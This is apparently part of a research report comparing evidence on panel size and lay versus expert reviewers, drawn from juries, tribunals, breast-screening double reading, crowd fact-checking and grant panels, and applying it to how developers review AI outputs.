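Four of the six studies recruited from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, so they have an interest in showing that its participants are useful. Its users have all chosen to do paid tasks online, and if people who make that choice tend to hold certain views, all four studies could be skewed in the same direction.

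A balanced panel, with equal numbers from each group, makes it easier to compare groups but gives a small minority as much weight as a large majority. Suppose 10% of the public belong to a group that makes up half the panel. If 60% of that group and 20% of everyone else object to a joke, 40% of the panel will object, compared with 24% of the public. Weighting the results to match the census corrects this, but it doesn't correct for differences between people on Prolific and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

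A company's users may not resemble the public either. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of attitudes, regular users of AI models like ChatGPT had nearly seven times the odds of being enthusiastic about the benefits, compared with other people, and about a third of the odds of being concerned about the risks. Respondents didn't rate outputs, but the results give a developer reason to doubt that its users' votes represent everyone else's views. People who have never used a chatbot can still be harmed by its output, for example if a neighbour asks it to write a cruel story about them.

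A small technical panel can be much less representative than a paid crowd, though. The 16 people who labelled toxic text for *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) were all men with university affiliations and some training in machine learning. The six students who labelled prompts as harmful or harmless for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) were aged about 20 to 25, although they came from several countries. These reviewers' technical skills gave them no obvious advantage in judging what other people would find harmful.

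Some small panels are better qualified than others because their members know the local context. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a project that tests whether AI models are safe in different cultures, used nine native speakers of Malay and six of Tamil in Singapore. They judged whether replies encouraged harm in the local legal and social context, which an outsider might misunderstand. Their median ages were 31.5 and 28 respectively, so they might be less reliable judges of what older Malay and Tamil speakers find offensive. To estimate how many people would object, a developer needs more reviewers for each output. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment collection, had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts.

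## Lay members in courts, tribunals and arbitration

Some legal systems have adopted rules that reduce the number of people deciding a case, much as AI developers choose to do when they replace reviewers with smaller panels of experts. Florida uses six jurors instead of twelve in most criminal trials. In 2012, employment judges in Great Britain began hearing unfair dismissal claims alone by default, without the two lay members who used to sit with them. The main weakness of this evidence is that the correct verdict is rarely known. A DNA test may establish it in a few cases, but researchers mostly have to measure how often decision-makers agree, how long they deliberate and who wins.

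### How the Supreme Court approved six jurors

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a man serving a life sentence who had argued that the Constitution entitled him to a jury of twelve. The Court called twelve a historical accident and said that a jury only had to be large enough to deliberate properly, resist outside intimidation and represent a cross-section of the community. It thought six people could do all this, and that experiments had shown "no discernible difference" between the verdicts of six-person and twelve-person juries.

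The Court relied on six sources for its claim, and a developer that shrinks its panel might well make the same one. Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) reviewed the sources in *Brief of Steven G. Calabresi et al. as Amici Curiae* and found no experiments. One source reported that a judge had noticed no difference with five-person juries. Another gave the impressions of a court clerk and three lawyers about 43 civil cases, and a third merely summarised those impressions. The other three were a second-hand speculation, an announcement of a study that had not yet begun and an article about saving money. The equivalent for a developer would be asking four project managers whether quality seemed about the same.

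Calabresi and his eleven co-signatories wrote to persuade the Court to overrule *Williams*, so they are not neutral, but their arithmetic is easy to check. One signatory, Michael Saks, also co-wrote the main statistical review of jury size and an earlier article on the subject, Smith and Saks (2008), in *In Honor of Walter O. Weyrauch*. Much of the case for twelve jurors therefore comes from a small group of scholars.

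### Who is missing from a small panel

If a group makes up 10% of the population, the chance that a randomly chosen jury of six includes none of its members is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For a jury of twelve, it is 0.9¹², or 28%. The same method gives the chance that a jury includes exactly one member of the group, or at least two.

| People on the panel | Nobody from the group | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
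| 3 | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 6 | 53% | 35% | 11% |
| 12 | 28% | 38% | 34% |

This also applies to AI review, because it depends only on random selection. It holds for any characteristic that one person in ten has, such as a stammer or a strong dislike of jokes about stammering.

Real juries aren't random samples, because judges excuse some people and lawyers reject others. But Calabresi and colleagues cite a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, which found a similar pattern. Black people made up 25% of those called for jury service but were absent from 2.1% of twelve-person juries and 28.1% of six-person ones. Random selection would have produced about 3% and 18%. The excess among six-person juries could be due to chance or to something about the cases that went to them.

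In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), eight years after *Williams*, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that five jurors were too few for a criminal trial, though they gave different reasons. Justice Blackmun reviewed research suggesting that smaller juries deliberated less well and were more likely to convict innocent people. But nearly all of it compared six jurors with twelve, so it was a better argument against the six-person juries allowed in *Williams* than against Georgia's five-person juries. Justice Powell wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere". Justice White thought that five jurors could not represent the community, although in *Williams* he had called the difference between twelve and six negligible. In the table, going from twelve jurors to six adds 25 percentage points to the chance that a jury has no one from the group, while going from six to five adds 6 points.

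In private notes that Smith and Saks quote, Blackmun worried about what he would do when a state proposed four jurors, then three, two and one. A developer can make a similar series of cuts by comparing each new panel only with the one before. Each cut, such as from six reviewers to five, may pass that test even if comparing the first panel with the last would show serious damage.

The U.S. Supreme Court may soon overturn *Williams*. It agreed in June 2026 to hear a new challenge to Florida's six-person juries and will hear argument on 13 January 2027, according to its docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026). The Florida Attorney General points out in the *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the Court approved these juries more than half a century ago. The justices could uphold *Williams* as precedent, or overturn it on historical grounds, without deciding which jury size produces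 more correct verdicts.

### Dissenters need an ally

In *Williams*, the Court also considered whether jurors in a minority could stand up to the others. It assumed that this depended on proportions, so that one juror against five would be in the same position as two against ten, but the research it cited had found otherwise. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people often gave up a correct judgment when everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer. A unanimous group of three put far more pressure on a dissenter than a group of eight that included another dissenter.

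The right-hand column of the table therefore matters as much as the first. If 10% of the population would see a weakness in the prosecution's case that others miss, about a third of twelve-person juries, but only a ninth of six-person ones, would include at least two people who see it, so that a dissenter has an ally.

Most reviewers of AI outputs work alone and never learn what their colleagues think, so they have no majority to resist. The finding matters when a developer brings reviewers together to settle disputed outputs. If only one of three physicians thinks the ibuprofen reply is dangerous, she has to hold out alone against the other two. A developer could let her send the reply to an outside pharmacist even if the other two disagree.

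### What twelve jurors do differently

Saks and Marti's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (1997) combined 17 studies comparing six-member and twelve-member juries. According to Smith and Saks, the studies covered 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Nine observed real juries, and the other eight used mock juries, in which volunteers decide an invented or re-enacted case. Both methods have drawbacks, since real juries of different sizes may hear different kinds of cases and mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison.

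Larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups. If jury size had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Smith and Saks misinterpret this as the chance that the two sizes perform equally well on this measure. The Cook County percentages are a better guide to how large the difference is, which the statistical test doesn't show.

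Twelve-person juries also deliberated for longer. Calabresi and colleagues add, drawing on several studies, that these juries raised more issues, argued more vigorously and remembered the evidence more accurately, both as a group and when researchers tested jurors individually afterwards. Saks and Marti called the memory advantage only a possibility. Members of small juries shared the speaking time more equally, which was the main advantage of the smaller size.

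Given the numbers in the table, one would expect larger juries to have better group memory. If one juror in ten remembers that a witness changed his story, a jury of twelve has a 72% chance of including someone who remembers, compared with 47% for a jury of six. That juror can then remind the others. Reviewers who work alone can't do this, so if one in ten knows about the kidney risk, the others will usually outvote her, however large the panel. The research on jurors' memory therefore supports letting reviewers share what they know, but only weakly supports hiring more of them.

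Long deliberation also suits trials better than AI review. A jury spends hours or days on one case, after lawyers for each side have pointed out the weaknesses in the other side's argument. A reviewer may have ten minutes for a chatbot's answer, and nobody is paid to argue that the answer is wrong. A panel would need an enormous budget to discuss all 4,000 daily answers in the invented medical example, but it could afford to discuss the 50 on which reviewers disagreed most.

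### Unpredictable verdicts and voting rules

Small juries are also less predictable. Suppose each juror picks a damages figure and the jury awards the average. Halving the number of jurors doesn't change the average award over many trials, but it makes awards about 41% more spread out, because the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the jury's size. According to a 1986 book by Hans and Vidmar, quoted by Calabresi and colleagues, more than two-thirds of twelve-person juries award close to what the whole community would, compared with half of six-person juries, and the smaller juries are four times as likely to make an extreme award. These figures are close to what sampling theory predicts, so they probably reflect the arithmetic more than observed trials.

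Variation between juries or reviewers matters much less to a developer that averages scores over thousands of outputs than to a claimant who must accept one jury's award.

The evidence on hung juries, which fail to reach a verdict, is mixed. Saks and Marti found that larger juries hung more often, which makes sense if verdicts must be unanimous, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees. But Luppi and Parisi (2013), in *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox*, report that US states that made their juries smaller, partly to avoid mistrials, did not see the expected drop in them. States may have changed other things at the same time, and jurors influence one another in ways that simple probability ignores.

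The best jury size also depends on the voting rule. *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) uses a mathematical model and finds that either a large jury that doesn't have to be unanimous or a small one that does works well. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose jurors vote independently, without discussion, and each has an 80% chance of voting to convict a guilty defendant and a 20% chance of voting to convict an innocent one.

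| Rule for conviction | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 of 6 | 26% | about 6 in 100,000 |
| All 12 of 12 | 7% | far fewer than 1 in a million |
| At least 10 of 12 | 56% | about 5 in a million |

Real juries convict far more often than this because they talk until they agree. But the table applies fairly well to reviewers who vote separately on whether an output is faulty. Twelve reviewers who must all agree to reject an output will let 93% of faulty outputs through. If ten votes are enough, they make fewer errors of both kinds than six reviewers who must be unanimous. A developer that changes its panel's size but keeps the old voting rule may therefore blame or credit the new reviewers for an effect of the voting rule.

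The best rule depends on how many guilty people a legal system would acquit to avoid convicting an innocent one. Lawyers call this number the Blackstonian ratio, after an eighteenth-century English judge who put it at ten. Parisi and Singh (2026) conclude in *Juries in Flux* that US states' choices about juries often don't fit the ratios the states say they want. AI developers rarely state such a ratio. A company that would rather withhold 50 good medical answers than release one dangerous one should let any single reviewer block an answer. That rule is probably too strict for low-stakes outputs such as wedding toasts.

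### Judges and juries at the same trial

Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) is the closest legal equivalent of giving the same outputs to lay reviewers and experts. Judges in 3,576 US criminal trials reported for it what they would have decided without a jury. The table counts each hung jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction.

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
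| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, but chance alone would produce about 61%, so kappa is only about 0.43. When they disagreed, the jury was the more lenient one about six times as often as the judge. If judges had decided every case, the share of defendants convicted would have risen from 67% to 83%.

In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study with more than 300 trials in four US jurisdictions. Almost half a century after the original trials, judges and juries agreed at about the same rate, and judges were again more likely to convict. This difference was clearest when the evidence was of medium strength, which suggests that judges needed less proof to convict. If so, judges and juries could understand the evidence equally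 well and still reach different verdicts.

Neither study shows whether the judge or the jury was right when they disagreed. On a question of guilt, one of them must be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, or 11% in the original study. A judge may know about a defendant's criminal record when the jury doesn't, which could make the judge more accurate or only more suspicious. The judge also decides alone, while twelve jurors deliberate together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of legal training from the effects of group size and discussion.

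Kalven and Zeisel thought that doubtful evidence gave jurors more freedom to follow their values. A jury is entitled to some of that freedom, because it speaks for the community and a US court can't normally overturn its acquittal. A contractor reviewing AI outputs has no such mandate to pass an incorrect drug dose because she feels sorry for the user. The study's design is more useful to a developer than its results, because a developer, unlike a criminal court, could often look up the facts in a sample of the disagreements and find out who was right.

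### Employment judges without lay members

In Great Britain, an employment tribunal traditionally had a judge and two lay members, one with experience on the employer's side of workplace disputes and the other on the employee's. All three had an equal vote, so the lay members could outvote the judge. From April 2012, judges sat alone by default in unfair dismissal cases, though they could still ask for lay members.

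"Lay" members here are those who aren't lawyers. An unfair dismissal claim often depends on whether a reasonable employer could have sacked someone for, say, swearing at a supervisor. A former personnel manager and a former union official may know more about that than the judge does. Their experience makes them experts by the usual test for expert checkers, so the reform arguably removed two workplace experts and kept the legal one. A developer makes a similar mistake if it brings in linguists to replace the customer service workers who review its complaints chatbot.

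It is very hard to tell whether the reform changed results. Also in April 2012, the government doubled the time new employees had to work before they could claim unfair dismissal, from one year to two. In July 2013 it introduced tribunal fees, and the number of claims fell steeply. Any change in how often claimants won could therefore be due to judges sitting alone or to the different mix of cases. Comparing judges who sat alone with full panels after 2012 has a similar problem, because judges could ask for lay members in cases that seemed to need them, and other types of case, such as discrimination claims, kept them by default.

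Counting how often lay members outvoted a judge would not measure their contribution either. A lay member who explains that most warehouses tolerate swearing may change the judge's mind, and the tribunal will then record a unanimous decision. To detect this, someone would have to record each person's view before the discussion. Developers can do this easily, and can also avoid the government's other problem by randomly assigning outputs to the old and new panels for a few weeks.

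### When the parties choose the panel

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, runs an arbitration service for customers who say a broker mistreated them. Larger claims go to three arbitrators. One used to come from the securities industry, but since 2011 customers have been able to choose a panel made up only of "public" arbitrators, who have no significant ties to the industry. Public arbitrators needn't be lay people in any other sense, and many are lawyers.

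Comparing how often each kind of panel awards customers money is not a reliable way to measure the effect of removing the industry member, because customers choose the panel themselves, usually on a lawyer's advice. Suppose that 100 customers have strong claims, which succeed 60% of the time before any panel, and 100 have weak claims, which succeed 20% of the time. If 75 of the customers with strong claims and 25 of those with weak claims choose all-public panels, those panels will award money in 50% of cases and the mixed panels in 30%, even though both kinds of panel treat every claim alike.

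Settlements distort the figures further. If brokers expect public arbitrators to be generous, they may settle the strongest claims before a hearing, leaving all-public panels with weaker cases and a lower award rate. Both sides can also reject and rank the arbitrators that FINRA proposes. Even a fair comparison would not show whether an industry arbitrator helps the others see that a trade was normal practice, or excuses bad practice because it is common.

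That last question applies in much the same way to AI review. An engineer who has spent her career at AI companies will spot faults that an outsider misses, but may have stopped noticing others that would shock one. Selection is a worse problem for a developer than for FINRA, where the customer and the broker want different things from the panel. A developer that wants to release a model chooses the reviewers, writes their instructions and decides which outputs they see, and usually no opposing party can reject a reviewer. If outputs pass more often after the developer changes the panel, it should first check whether the new reviewers were given easier outputs.

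## Panel size and lay reviewers in medicine, fact-checking and research funding

Courts and tribunals seldom learn which of their verdicts were wrong. Breast screening programmes learn of their errors more often, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is cancer, and many cancers that radiologists miss are diagnosed later. Researchers have also compared how well one radiologist and two radiologists read the same images, which changes the number of experts but not their expertise. Fact-checkers and research funders have less reliable ways of finding out who was right, but some of their panels include lay people.

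### A second radiologist

Radiologists screening for breast cancer look for something rare, much like reviewers searching for dangerous chatbot replies. In double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. A consensus meeting or an arbitrator may then have to settle disagreements (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Recalling a healthy woman for further tests is equivalent to a false rejection, and missing a cancer is equivalent to a false acceptance.

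*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings that two radiologists each read without seeing the other's verdict.

| | First radiologist alone | Both radiologists | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 (6.2 per 1,000) | 698 (7.0 per 1,000) | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |

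The second radiologist raised the number of cancers found by 13%. Only 13% of the additional recalls turned out to be cancer, compared with 21% of the first radiologist's, presumably because the first had already found most of the obvious ones. Each extra cancer found took about 1,200 extra readings and came with six or seven false alarms. That may well be worthwhile for cancer, but it would not be for low-stakes AI outputs such as wedding toasts.

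*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a smaller study of 28,636 women, reports a similar result. Two radiologists found 148 cancers and one found 137, while the second radiologist raised the recall rate from 4.6% to 4.8%. Only 5.6% of the mammograms needed consensus or arbitration. The estimate is imprecise because the difference is only 11 cancers. Dropping the second radiologist would have missed 12% of the cancers that the pair found in the larger study and 7% in the smaller one. Neither percentage includes cancers that both radiologists missed.

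The smaller study also included a cheaper arrangement, in which two radiologists read a woman's first screening and one read each later screening. This arrangement found 138 cancers, only one more than single reading. A developer that can afford second opinions on only some outputs therefore needs a good way to choose them.

### Letting AI choose what gets a second reading

The MASAI trial, in Sweden's public screening programme, used AI risk scores to determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 on a 10-point scale, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

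*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The later results, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed a clearer difference, with 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, an increase of 29%. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that means 44% fewer readings, each mammogram got 1.12 readings on average instead of two, so about one in eight had a second reader.

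Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed only to show that they would not be meaningfully more common with AI. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly not recalled, was 98.5% in both groups.

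The MASAI trial changed three things at once. Radiologists did fewer readings, the second readings went to the riskiest mammograms, and the software also advised the radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out. The trial is therefore not proof that half the experts can do the same work. The double-reading studies suggest that removing second readers without adding AI would have lowered the number of cancers found. Measuring that directly would have required a third group of women whose mammograms went to one radiologist with no AI.

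The software was good at choosing which mammograms a second radiologist should read. In a separate set of mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, so a second radiologist who read only the top-scoring mammograms would still see most of those cancers. It gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. AI judges of chatbot replies may be much worse at choosing what needs a second reading, since they have unanimously approved replies that clinicians rejected. A developer should test whether its AI judge gives high risk scores to known faults before using it to choose which replies a second expert reads.

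Replacing the second reader with software also worked reasonably well before modern AI. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* lists a 2008 comparison with British-style double reading. One radiologist or trained reader using the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 and two readers found 7.06, but the software raised the recall rate from 3.4% to 3.9%. All the readers had at least six years' experience, so the result may not apply to novices.

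### Pooling several diagnoses

A screening programme with only two radiologists can recall a woman if either one is suspicious, which catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. If it requires both to be suspicious, it recalls fewer healthy women but misses more cancers. Larger groups can reduce both kinds of error.

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined several radiologists' independent verdicts on mammograms under three rules: a majority vote, a quorum (recalling a woman if at least a set number of radiologists want to) and a weighted quorum. All three rules led to more detected cancers and fewer recalls of healthy women than single radiologists' verdicts did, and the group outperformed even its best member.

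The table shows how this can happen, assuming each radiologist finds 80% of cancers, wrongly recalls 10% of healthy women and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Recall the woman if | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, working alone, is suspicious | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two is suspicious | 96% | 19% |
| Both of two are suspicious | 64% | 1% |
| At least two of three are suspicious | 90% | 3% |
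| At least two of five are suspicious | 99% | 8% |

Real radiologists miss some of the same cancers, which reduces the effective panel size and therefore the benefit. Still, a developer with five reviewers per output should consider a quorum of two before choosing a majority vote, particularly if missing a fault is worse than a false alarm.

Kurvers, Wolf and colleagues found in later work on medical diagnosis that pooling works best among doctors of similar accuracy. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 89% of the time, so the best doctor does better alone. But a hospital that doesn't know which doctor is best should still pool their verdicts, because a doctor chosen at random from the three would be right only 78% of the time. Similarly,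 AI developers often don't know which of their new reviewers is most accurate.

Pooling readings has also improved accuracy on images other than mammograms. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) combined the judgments of chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists. Thirteen raters judged 300 X-rays of the lower back, and 14 judged 100 MRI scans. Accuracy improved for both kinds of image.

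Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, took physicians' independent lists of possible diagnoses for written medical cases and merged them into a single weighted list. Groups of two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own fields. A developer that replaces several general practitioners with one cardiologist could therefore lose accuracy even on questions about the heart. The nonspecialists had medical training, though, so the study doesn't show that nine crowd workers could replace the cardiologist.

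### Lay people and professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking research comes closer to the case of replacing a lay crowd with experts, because it has compared large untrained groups with a few professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles selected by Facebook algorithms, which favoured articles that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article separately. The 1,128 lay raters, Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

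The professionals often disagreed. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, and all three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the articles. On political articles, the correlation was 0.56.

Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of lay groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. When the raters could see who had published each article, the average rating from eight people had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not significantly different from the correlation of 0.62 between professionals. With 22 people it was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Without the publisher's name, it took 12 people to reach 0.57.

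The comparison flatters the crowd, however. It sets the crowd's correlation with the average of three professionals, which is steadier than one person's ratings, against the correlation between single professionals. If the professionals' ratings vary by similar amounts, a fourth professional of the same quality would have a correlation with the average of

0.62 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.62)) ≈ 0.72.

So even 22 lay people were probably a little worse than one additional professional. That is still impressive, because 22 lay ratings took 13 minutes in total, at about 36 seconds each, while a professional could spend up to half an hour on an article. Ten lay ratings cost about 90 cents in total.

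Using only lay raters with above-average political knowledge roughly halved the number needed to match the correlation between professionals, but it didn't significantly improve a group of 26. At that size, averaging had already removed most of the noise from the weaker raters. A developer with a large lay panel may therefore gain more from keeping only the half that scores best on a test of relevant knowledge and saving the money than from paying for a more knowledgeable panel of the same size.

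Converting the crowd's average ratings into verdicts revealed more errors. Using 26 raters and a cut-off score, Allen and colleagues correctly classified articles as true or not true about 83% of the time when the professionals were unanimous and 74% when they weren't. Because the professionals' verdicts were treated as the correct answers, the crowd was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them, even if the professionals were mistaken.

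Allen and colleagues describe most of the headlines as implausible, which probably made them easier to judge without research. The study therefore supports using lay groups to find claims that look wrong, but it is very weak evidence about omissions that only a pharmacist would notice, such as the missing kidney warning in the ibuprofen reply.

### Community Notes

In January 2025, when xAI was about to replace generalists with specialists, Meta announced a change in the opposite direction. It would replace its expert fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads with Community Notes, a system that X introduced in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes correcting posts, and a note appears once a diverse group of users agrees that it is helpful. YouTube and TikTok have since tried similar systems, according to *Trust the crowd*.

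These systems could be better or worse than experts in accuracy, speed or coverage, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these measures for evidence about another.

The recent evidence on accuracy is indirect. *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones, but this measures how persuasive the corrections are, and they could persuade people and still be wrong. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that users rated notes as more helpful if they cited unbiased sources. This is encouraging because readers can check a cited source, but the ratings are opinions, and users can give them without checking.

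Volunteers can write many Community Notes quickly and cheaply, which is one of the main arguments for the system. But a note doesn't help most readers until enough people with different views have approved it, and a false post can spread in the meantime. A developer that waits for a large panel to agree before blocking a harmful output could face the same delay. The raters in Allen and colleagues' study each gave one quick rating and didn't have to agree, so the study's low cost and short times don't apply to Community Notes.

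A large crowd can check far more posts than a few professionals can, but volunteers choose what to check, and research cited in *Trust the crowd* found that they more often check claims by people with opposing views. A false claim that circulates only among people who agree with it may therefore go unchecked. The approval rule can also keep a correct note from appearing if one political side refuses to rate it helpful. Developers can avoid the selection problem by assigning outputs to reviewers at random, as Allen and colleagues did with articles.

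### Patients on grant panels

Research funders have no equivalent of a medical biopsy to confirm which proposals deserved funding, so studies of their panels can show whether lay members change decisions, but not whether they improve them.

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a non-profit organisation authorised by the US Congress, funds research meant to help patients choose between treatments. In its first funding round, in 2012, three scientists scored each of 480 proposals. Two new scientists, a patient and a "stakeholder", such as a nurse or patient advocate, then reviewed the best third. A 21-member panel met to discuss and score the top 98. *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014) reports that only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the first three scientists' top 25.

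The patients and stakeholders may not account for the other 12, because new scientists and a discussion could also have changed the ranking. PCORI could have isolated the effect of its lay members by having a second panel, made up only of scientists, discuss the same 98 proposals. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, cites a study in which rankings of the same proposals by 11 reviewers and by two reviewers agreed poorly (kappa 0.36). Choosing reviewers carefully may not improve agreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to one another mostly had little or no association with agreement.

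In a pilot at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, experts reviewed the proposals first, and then a trained community committee reviewed them again. The committee's input led to funding for nine projects that the usual method would not have selected, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. Because the experts had already given their verdicts, these nine decisions are easier to attribute to the committee.

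PCORI's lay reviewers appeared to be stricter than its scientists in the first round but were more lenient in five later funding cycles. In those cycles, scientists gave an average score of 4.9 before discussion and patients and stakeholders gave 4.2, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). These figures come from *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, by Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, which analyzed 1,312 applications from 2013 to 2015. A difference in strictness doesn't change the ranking of applications as long as every panel has the same mix of members.

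Discussion brought the groups' scores closer together, probably more by moving patients and stakeholders toward the scientists than the reverse. The scientists' ratings of a proposal's technical merit before the discussion were the best predictor of everyone's final scores, including the patients'. In one 2013 cycle, scientists changed their scores by more than two points 16% of the time, compared with 26% for patients and 31% for stakeholders, according to a presentation by PCORI (2013). The patients may simply have learned about weaknesses in the methods, but one reviewer also described "self-censorship on the part of patients", who felt they had no right to an opinion alongside the scientists.

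Scientists and patients also had different priorities. In the same presentation, 88% of scientists and 51% of patients said that rigorous methods were very important to their final scores, while 71% of scientists and 83% of patients said the same of patient-centredness. A proposal could score well on both, so patients' preferences did not have to displace quality.

*Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) analysed 925 survey responses from reviewers. In every cycle, more than 90% of each group of reviewers agreed that patients and stakeholders gave valuable input. Reviewers said that patients and stakeholders noticed whether a study asked too much of its participants and whether it measured outcomes that patients cared about. About 20 people commented on lay members' lack of technical expertise, a third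 of whom were patients or stakeholders themselves. PCORI's own staff ran the survey, which may have discouraged harsher answers.

The US Department of Defense's breast cancer research programme gives lay reviewers a narrower job. Breast cancer organisations nominate survivors of the disease, who mainly judge a project's likely impact. According to *Fostering Innovation Through Peer Review*, the programme doesn't expect them to assess the project's research strategy. In CDMRP's *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, a survey from 1995 to 1997, the programme's managers report that survivors and scientists both became more supportive of this arrangement after serving together. The two groups also gave similar weight to the main features of a proposal. But each year at least a third of participants did not complete both questionnaires, and people who enjoyed the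 experience may have been more likely to reply.

Survivors made up 15% of the people surveyed. If they held the same share of votes on a panel and scored a proposal two points better than the scientists did, they would improve its average by only 0.3 points. At PCORI, where patients and stakeholders held half the seats, the same difference would improve the average by one point. If a developer adds one lay reviewer to a panel of six experts, that reviewer is unlikely to change many results unless she can persuade the others or has a separate vote on the questions she knows best.

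### How closely these settings match AI review

| Setting | What varied | How researchers judged who was right | Effect | Match with reviewing AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | One radiologist or two | Further tests, including biopsy | 8–13% more cancers found, with more recalls | Close for rare factual faults that experts can recognise |
| Pooled diagnosis | Number of doctors, and sometimes their specialty | Known diagnoses | Groups beat individuals | Close when reviewers work separately, but all had professional training or were students |
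| MASAI | Number of readings, choice of second readings and AI advice | Diagnosed cancers, including those found between screenings | 29% more cancers found with 44% less reading | Close for experts assisted by AI, poor for cutting experts alone |
| Lay fact-checking | Expertise, number of people and depth of research | Professionals' ratings | 22 lay people probably just below one extra professional | Fairly close for claims that look wrong, poor for hidden omissions |
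| Community Notes | Expertise, number of people and who chooses what to check | Changes in readers' confidence, and users' helpfulness ratings | Corrections about as persuasive as experts' | Weak, because developers usually assign outputs |
| Patients on grant panels | Lay membership, along with new scientists and discussion in PCORI's first round | No independent test of which proposals were best | 12 of PCORI's first top 25 were new | Fairly close for judging what users need, poor for factual accuracy |

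## Combining lay reviewers with experts, and testing a change of panel

A developer that can afford some experts can still use lay reviewers alongside them. Seven people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said limits on money, time or other resources kept them from using experts regularly. Lay reviewers can screen outputs for the experts, apply a scoring guide that experts wrote, or judge some qualities of an output while experts judge others. Each arrangement tends to let through a different kind of fault.

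### Lay reviewers screen and experts settle disputes

Suppose three lay reviewers judge each answer separately. The developer accepts an answer if all three pass it, discards it if all three reject it, and sends it to an expert if they disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of 4,000 daily answers, the experts read 800 a day instead of all 4,000.

The experts never see a fault that all three lay reviewers miss. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of noticing that an output lacks a kidney warning, all three will miss the omission 86% of the time.

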